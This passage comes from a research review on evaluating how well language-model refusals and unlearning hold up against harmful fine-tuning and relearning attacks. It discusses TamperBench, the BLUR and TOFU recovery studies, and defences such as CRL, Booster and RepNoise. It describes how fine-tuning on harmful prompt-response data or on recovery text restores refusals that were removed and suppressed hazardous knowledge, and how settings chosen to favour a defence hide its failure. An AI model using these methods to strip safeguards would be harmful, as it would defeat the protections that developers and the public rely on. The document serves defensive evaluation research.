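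Hossain and colleagues also tested base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be chat assistants, so they can serve as rough controls for refusal training. After harmful fine-tuning, the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B each refused about 10% of harmful requests on average. By this measure, the chat model had lost almost all of its extra tendency to refuse. The chat version of Qwen3-4B kept a little more, refusing 15% of requests compared with 9% for its base version.

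### Why the small spread says little about format

The six attacks all used 1,350 examples from the same collection of harmful prompts and responses, and two of them used identical data with different training methods. None used harmful articles or multiple-choice questions. TamperBench therefore shows that several variations on one dataset work about equally well, which is much narrower than showing that format doesn't matter.

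A chat model's training data needs a layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Hossain and colleagues included three layouts in their search over training settings because earlier work had found that the choice can matter. They reported only the best run for each attack, so the means don't show how much worse the results would have been with a poor layout.

Attacks that already scored about 0.8 also had little room to differ. If two formats each remove nearly all refusals, their scores will be close even if one needs much less data or training to do it.

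The differences that appeared may have causes other than format. Translation changes the language, and the added wording changes the content of the examples. If the test requests included the same added wording, those attacks also differed in their test prompts. But the French result suggests that exact wording isn't essential, since StrongREJECT's requests are in English.

A lower score doesn't always mean more refusals. The base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused about equally often, but the smaller model averaged 0.76 across the harmful attacks, compared with 0.84 for the larger one, because its answers were less specific and convincing. French data might similarly have lowered the quality of the answers without preserving more refusals.

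### When the data changes the verdict

The choice between harmless and harmful data can decide whether a defence appears to work. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful prompts lie close together, which should make it harder for the model to give a detailed answer to any one of them. Hossain and colleagues compared a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had this defence with the original model:

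| Fine-tuning data | Without the defence | With CRL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Harmful | 0.85 | 0.85 |

CRL lowers the harmfulness score by 26% with harmless data but makes no difference with harmful data. A developer who requires a reduction of at least 20% would therefore adopt CRL only if they tested it with harmless data.

Format may contribute to this contrast, because the harmless data was prose from books and the harmful data was prompts with responses. Harmless instructions weakened refusals in most of the runs described earlier, but TamperBench didn't include them. CRL might protect a model against fine-tuning on book prose but not on Alpaca, which would matter to a company whose customers fine-tune its models on instructions.

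Whether CRL appears to help also depends on which model grades the answers. The scores in the table come from GPT-4o mini. When a smaller model trained to imitate such grades was used instead, the average score after harmful fine-tuning was 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it. By that measure, CRL appears to help slightly, although most of the harm remains.

A defence can look much better than CRL did when the harmful attack is weaker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They then tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR, to best resist this attack. Booster tries to limit how much a step of harmful fine-tuning can improve the model's fit to harmful data, and TAR trains a model against simulated attacks.

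Tuned in this way, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It helped the base version of Llama-3-8B much less, cutting its score from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every model in the comparison scored at least 0.82, whichever defence it had, tuned or not.

At 16 examples per step, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, only about 20 of them harmful. A low score after so little harmful training may be useful to a company that screens its customers' data and lets only a few harmful examples through. It is almost no evidence of how well Booster would work against someone who has downloaded the weights and can choose all the data. The weakened attack reduced both the share of harmful data and the amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show which reduction made Booster look effective.

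One test with strong harmful data was usually enough to show that a defence in TamperBench failed. Where the score was above 0.8, testing another format could hardly have changed that conclusion. Format could matter a great deal, though, for a future defence that resists fine-tuning on harmful prompts and responses. Layered RMU seemed to resist fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning on raw text recovered much of what it had suppressed. A defence against the loss of refusals could likewise resist one format and fail against another.

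*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case testing across the full range of changes someone could make to a released model, including fine-tuning, pruning and merging it with other models. Developers have published little testing of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. It also notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm.

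### Refusal compared with unlearning

Instead of using unlearning, developers sometimes train a model to refuse questions about the facts they want to suppress. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues compared the two approaches on the ten TOFU authors from their main experiment. They used gradient ascent or NPO to suppress the authors' names in some models. They trained other models to say that they didn't know, or used DPO to make them prefer a refusal to the right answer.

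They then fine-tuned all the models on name questions about other authors, worded the same way as the forgotten questions. The models trained to decline had stopped giving the names sooner during suppression training, but nearly all the names returned within a few steps of recovery fine-tuning. The models suppressed with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer names. The two-factor formula predicts this result if refusal-style training leaves the names intact and unlearning at least partly suppresses them.

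The general damage from gradient ascent may explain some of the difference, since a model that has become worse at answering any question that asks for a name would also recover fewer names. Declining questions about ten fictitious authors is also a much narrower behavior than refusing harmful requests, which developers train with far more varied data.

The appendix doesn't show whether refusal-style training is more sensitive to format than unlearning, because the comparison used recovery data in only one wording. Same-author questions failed to restore the names after gradient ascent. If they did restore the names in the models trained to decline, the wording of the data would matter less for refusals than for unlearning.

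Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether refusals are generally more fragile. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten permitted biology questions restored slightly more capability after DPO than after NPO. But suppression by JensUn, which also trains a model towards a fixed refusal, held after 400 steps of fine-tuning on either neighbouring or unrelated questions. Refusal training can therefore produce lasting suppression, at least for the small set of facts and two kinds of recovery data in that test.

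## Is the difference due to format or to training effort?

Some reported differences between kinds of recovery data come largely from how much training each kind received. In the best-documented case, a ranking of datasets mostly disappeared once models were trained for the same number of steps on each dataset. Other differences remain when the number of steps is equal, but few evaluations include this control.

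### The ranking in BLUR

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, tested whether recovery depends on how closely the topic of the recovery data matches that of the forgotten material. They suppressed Harry Potter trivia, the knowledge tested by WMDP, and facts about 200 famous people from the RWKU benchmark. They then fine-tuned each suppressed model on one of three sets of text, none of which was meant to contain the answers. For the famous people, the closest set described films and celebrities, and the middle set described popular car brands. The furthest set was 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" in all three cases.

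They scored each written answer by its overlap with the answer that the original model had given:

ROUGE-L recall = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the original answer

A common subsequence is a series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, possibly with gaps. If the original answer was "Harry sees his parents in the mirror" and the new one is "He sees his dead parents", the longest common subsequence is "sees his parents". It contains three of the original answer's seven words, so the score is 0.43.

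| Knowledge | Suppression | Before recovery | Closest text | Middle text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
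| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

In eight of the nine rows, text on a closer topic produced a higher score. The exception is NPO on the famous people, where text about cars did slightly better than text about celebrities. Hu and colleagues write that fine-tuning raised the score in every case, but filler text lowered it on the famous people with all three methods.

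Word overlap is a loose measure of recovered knowledge because it also counts words such as "the" and "is". The WMDP models had lost fluency as well as facts. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. When the original model was used to score answers to the forgotten questions, their perplexity rose from 1.5 before gradient ascent to 229 after it, so the later answers were close to gibberish. Training on almost any fluent English could have repaired some of that damage and raised the overlap without restoring any facts.

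### The same comparison with equal steps

Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the ranking. The three recovery sets differed in size, and the scores came from the end of one pass over each set. A larger set therefore gave the model more training:

Steps = passes × number of examples ÷ batch size

The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights. With a batch size of 16, one pass over 160 paragraphs takes 10 updates, while one pass over 20 paragraphs takes two.

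The other problem is that recovery can peak partway through a run and then fall, so the ranking of the sets can depend on when recovery is measured. On WMDP after NPO, the closest and middle sets happened to have the same number of steps. The middle set was ahead after two steps, but the closest set was ahead at the end of the pass.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of each that keeps the model closer to its original outputs. They trained on every recovery set for the same number of steps (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for the famous people), scored the model after each step and reported the best score. The advantage of the closest text largely disappeared. The middle set often did nearly as well, and on Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as the other two.

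In BLUR, the same kind of filler raised the Harry Potter score by less than 0.01 in models suppressed with gradient ascent or NPO. An evaluator could therefore conclude either that filler does nothing or that it works as well as text about Harry Potter, depending mainly on how long they trained. Yoon and colleagues suppressed their own copies of the models, so training length may not be the only difference between the two studies.

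Training for equal steps also repeats smaller sets more often. Thirty steps with a batch of 16 use 480 examples, which is 24 passes over 20 paragraphs but three passes over 160. Reporting the best step favours data whose scores vary more between steps, especially when the evaluator picks that step using the same questions that supply the final score. The reanalysis shows that BLUR's ranking was unreliable, but topic may still have an effect.

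Yoon and colleagues attribute the remaining pattern to wording, but this explanation is less convincing. On the similarity scale described earlier, the three Harry Potter sets scored between 0.177 and 0.189 against the test questions. Even "Lorem ipsum" falls in that range, so these scores probably reflect little more than chance.

The TOFU experiment is much better evidence for an effect of wording, because both recovery sets had the same learning rate and number of steps. The same-author questions had still recovered no names after 47 steps. Too few steps can't easily explain that, though a different learning rate might have changed the result.

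The dispute over BLUR was about topic, but the same problem is even more likely to affect comparisons between formats. Articles are usually much longer than questions, so the amount of training rarely matches unless the evaluator deliberately equalizes it.

### Learning rate

A learning rate that suits one format may be too low or too high for another. Suppose that fine-tuning on multiple choice brings a suppressed model to 35%, 44% and 41% accuracy at a low, medium and high learning rate, while raw text brings it to 31%, 39% and 48%. Multiple choice would lead by five points at the medium rate, but raw text would lead by four if each format were compared at its best rate. An evaluator should also try a still higher rate, since raw text was still improving at the top of the range.

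Different formats might well need different learning rates. A four-token date supplies only 1% of the loss in a 400-token article, but it might supply nearly all of the loss in a question-answer pair scored on the answer alone. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so the article wouldn't need a learning rate 100 times as high, but there is little reason to expect the same rate to be best for both.

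Deeb and Roger showed how much a wide search over training settings can matter when they tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. They took a model supplied by RepNoise's developers and divided its dataset into parts that contained little information about one another. They then tried many more combinations of learning rate and number of passes through the data than they had for ordinary unlearning methods. With the best settings, the defended model became as accurate on the held-out part as the original model did after fine-tuning.

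Deeb and Roger conclude that an extensive search can get around defences designed to resist fine-tuning. A low score at a single learning rate could therefore mean that the defence works, that the format is wrong or that the rate is wrong.

An additional test in *RepSelect* illustrates the problem. In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the suppressed Llama model on short statements of WMDP facts, with a learning rate chosen so that recovery levelled off within ten passes. The model's average probability for the correct answer rose from 2.0% to 3.8%, compared with 16.8% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. In the additional test, they used the same settings with biology web pages, and the probability rose only to 2.1%.

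The web pages differed from the statements in both format and content, and the learning rate had been set for the statements. The result shows that these web pages had little effect at that rate. It is much weaker evidence of how well the defence would resist articles.

### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Yoon and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). In TOFU models where unlearning could update all the weights, LoRA recovered the names faster and more completely. They suggest that restricting updates to a few parameters speeds up recovery.

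However, the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the full fine-tuning runs used 0.000002, 50 times lower. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but without a search over rates for each method, we can't tell whether the rate for the full runs was simply too low. In the Wikipedia experiments, by contrast, McKinney and colleagues recovered RMU models by training all the weights, while Dang and colleagues used LoRA and recovered much less.

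A defence can also resist one fine-tuning method but not another. Deeb and Roger note that the defence TAR is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. If one team fine-tunes on articles with LoRA and another fine-tunes on questions by changing all the weights, a difference between their results is weak evidence about format.

The comparison strengthens the TOFU result on wording. Same-question data recovered more than same-author data after all three suppression methods, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although the amount recovered depended on the training method.

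### Number of steps

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that outside testers have undone defences within several hundred training steps when developers had said they would last for thousands. Part of the problem is that the amount of training in a step varies. A thousand steps at a very low learning rate may change a model less than a hundred at a higher one, and a step with a batch size of 64 uses 64 times as many examples as a step with a batch size of one.

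Stopping early also confuses speed with the amount that fine-tuning can eventually recover. A simple curve separates them:

Points recovered after t steps = C × (1 − e^(−r·t))

C is the most that a format can recover, and r is how fast it approaches that limit. Suppose multiple choice has a C of 20 points and an r of 0.10, while raw text has a C of 30 points and an r of 0.02. After 10 steps, multiple choice has recovered 12.6 points and raw text only 5.4. After 100 steps, multiple choice has levelled off at 20.0 points and raw text has reached 25.9. A paper that reported only the result at 10 steps, or only the result at 100, would mislead its readers about the other.

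The same distinction matters for defences. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) propose LOCUS, a method that looks for the parts of a model that contribute most to a hazardous capability and then changes mainly those. To compare its resistance to fine-tuning with that of other methods, they started every model at about 40% accuracy on WMDP and fine-tuned it briefly on material from the target subject.

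The LOCUS model recovered more slowly than the models that recovered the most, but its accuracy still rose substantially. Das and Roy describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". A shorter test would have made the method look more robust, and a recovery format that works slowly could have hidden its weakness entirely.

### Nine recent evaluations

The table compares nine evaluations of unlearning from 2025 and 2026. The last column shows whether the researchers gave a control model the same recovery fine-tuning.

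| Evaluation | Suppressed with | Recovered with | Scored by | Recovery training and settings tried | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Documents for WMDP, chat and trivia for Harry Potter | Running text | Overlap of written answers | One pass | No |
| Yoon and colleagues | Mainly questions and answers | Questions and answers, with prose in smaller tests | Mainly written answers | Up to 47 steps on TOFU, one learning rate for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning | Yes, on TOFU |
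| *RepSelect*, on WMDP | Short statements | Short statements of other facts | Probability of the correct answer | Ten passes, best one reported | No |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, on WMDP | Short statements | Short statements of other facts | Multiple choice | Not given in the main text | No |
| Das and Roy | Hazardous prompts matched with harmless ones | Samples from the target subject, format not given in the main text | Multiple choice | Short run, three random seeds | None in the main text |
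| Qian and colleagues | Long documents for the released RMU model | Multiple choice and raw text | Multiple choice | One learning rate | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and answers | Questions and answers | Completing the answer word for word | One to ten passes, more than one optimiser | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Multiple choice for NPO, documents for RMU | Multiple choice and documents | Letter and text | Varied the number of samples | Only in a separate TOFU test |
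| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on the forbidden subject | Running text | Multiple choice and fill-in | Up to 10,000 steps, two full and two LoRA runs | Yes |

Five of the nine studies used only one format for recovery data about the suppressed subject, apart from an additional test with web pages in *RepSelect*. Das and Roy's study may have done the same. Only three studies, by Yoon et al., Qian et al. and Feng et al., compared two formats. Only three of the nine used a control model in their main recovery test.

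This report includes these nine papers because they bear on its questions, so work that compares formats is probably overrepresented. Most of the defences proposed in these papers were tested against only one main recovery format. Qian and colleagues tested Layered Unlearning against two, and in some tests its apparent advantage disappeared when the format changed.

Some of the single-format tests have strengths. O'Brien and colleagues trained for far longer than most and had an unusually good control. *RepSelect* covers three model families and five datasets, and it uses passages instead of short statements for its facts about famous people. But each dataset has one main recovery format, so readers can't separate the effect of the format from that of the facts.

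### Showing several formats side by side

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for different formats side by side instead of giving a single score. The table below does this with invented numbers for one suppressed model and adds a control. Each cell gives the suppressed model's accuracy, then the control's.

| Recovery data | Choosing a letter | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% / 26% | 3% / 1% |
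| Raw text | 47% / 31% | 22% / 4% |
| Questions and answers | 41% / 27% | 25% / 3% |
| Multiple choice | 49% / 33% | 9% / 1% |
| Short statements | 44% / 28% | 19% / 2% |

Multiple choice gives the highest letter score, but all four formats differ from the control by similar amounts. The gap is 16 points for raw text, multiple choice and short statements, and 14 for questions and answers. The formats differ more on written answers, where the gap is 22 points for questions and answers but only 8 for multiple choice. A paper that reported only multiple-choice recovery and letter scoring would not show this difference.

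A table like this is reliable only if training was tuned for each format. If all four formats used a learning rate chosen for multiple choice, the table would favour multiple choice despite looking thorough.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment could start with the same set of facts written as raw text, as questions and answers, and as multiple choice. The experimenter would make three suppressed models with the same unlearning method, using a different format for each. All three should start the recovery test at about the same accuracy. Keeping the unlearning method fixed avoids the problem in Feng and colleagues' experiment, where the method changed along with the suppression format.

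The experimenter would then fine-tune copies of each suppressed model on raw text, questions and answers, multiple choice or short statements, at three learning rates:

3 suppression formats × 4 recovery formats × 3 learning rates = 36 runs

The control never learned the facts, so it needs no suppression. Fine-tuning it in four formats at three learning rates adds 12 runs, bringing the total to 48. Each model gets a letter score and a written-answer score, for a total of 96 scores. With another 12 runs on the original model, one could calculate Deeb and Roger's recovery rate.

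Testing the effect of the number of steps needs no extra runs, because the experimenter can save copies of the model during training, but the experimenter must decide what to hold equal. If an article has 400 tokens and a question-answer pair has 40, training for equal steps with the same batch size uses ten times as much text for the articles, while training on equal amounts of text takes ten times as many steps for the questions. The simplest solution is to plot recovery against both steps and amount of text. If raw text is ahead on both plots, neither extra text nor extra steps can easily explain its lead. If it is ahead on only one, the plots show how much more text or how many more steps it needs to gain that lead.

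This design needs little compute by the standards of recent work. The main experiments in *RepSelect* included 3,600 recovery runs, which took 325 hours on a single graphics processor, or about five and a half minutes each. At that rate, 48 runs would take between four and five hours. Long articles would take more time, and the experimenter should repeat each run with several random seeds, but the experiment would still be far smaller than the search behind *RepSelect*.

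The control is harder to obtain, except for invented facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues could serve as a pair.

### Choosing settings and reporting results

Each format has results from three learning rates and several saved copies per run, so the experimenter has to decide which result represents it. Reporting the highest score makes the format look better than it is, because that score is partly due to luck.

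This error grows with the number of attempts. With 157 questions and a true accuracy of 40%, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the best of three would average 3.3 points above the true accuracy, and the best of twelve 6.4 points. An evaluator who tried twelve settings for raw text and three for multiple choice would therefore report, on average, a three-point lead for raw text even if the two formats were equally effective. Real attempts share the same questions and often the same training run, which usually reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

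Giving every format the same number of attempts removes much of the bias from the comparison between formats, though a format with more erratic results would still gain more from selecting the best attempt. The scores themselves remain biased, which matters when a developer has promised that accuracy will stay below some limit.

The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another. Deeb and Roger's datasets have five parts of 157 questions each. An experimenter could use three parts for recovery fine-tuning, one to choose the learning rate and stopping point, and one for the reported score. Rotating the parts would extend the reported score to all 785 questions, but would take five times as many runs.

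This also matches what an attacker could do. An adversary trying to recover unknown facts can hold back some of the facts they already know, tune their attack on those, and hope that the same settings work for the rest. *RepSelect* reports the highest score from ten passes on the grounds that an adversary would stop at the most successful point, but an adversary can't identify that point without being able to check the unknown answers.

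Developers' choice of settings for the defence raises the same problem. *RepSelect* tried 30 combinations of unlearning settings for each method, looking for the lowest recovery on the same held-out questions used for the final scores. Its main figure averages the ten best results. The paper acknowledges that this makes every method look better, and it repeats the comparison using the median of the 30 attempts. The *RepSelect* method kept most of its lead, so a lucky choice of settings doesn't explain that lead.

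The median can't correct for having tuned against only one kind of attack. In all 30 attempts on WMDP, the researchers aimed to resist fine-tuning on short statements. They searched separately for settings that would resist worked examples placed in the prompt, so the two sets of results don't show that a single model withstands both. A developer could test this directly by tuning a defence against one recovery format and reporting how it does against a format not used in the tuning.
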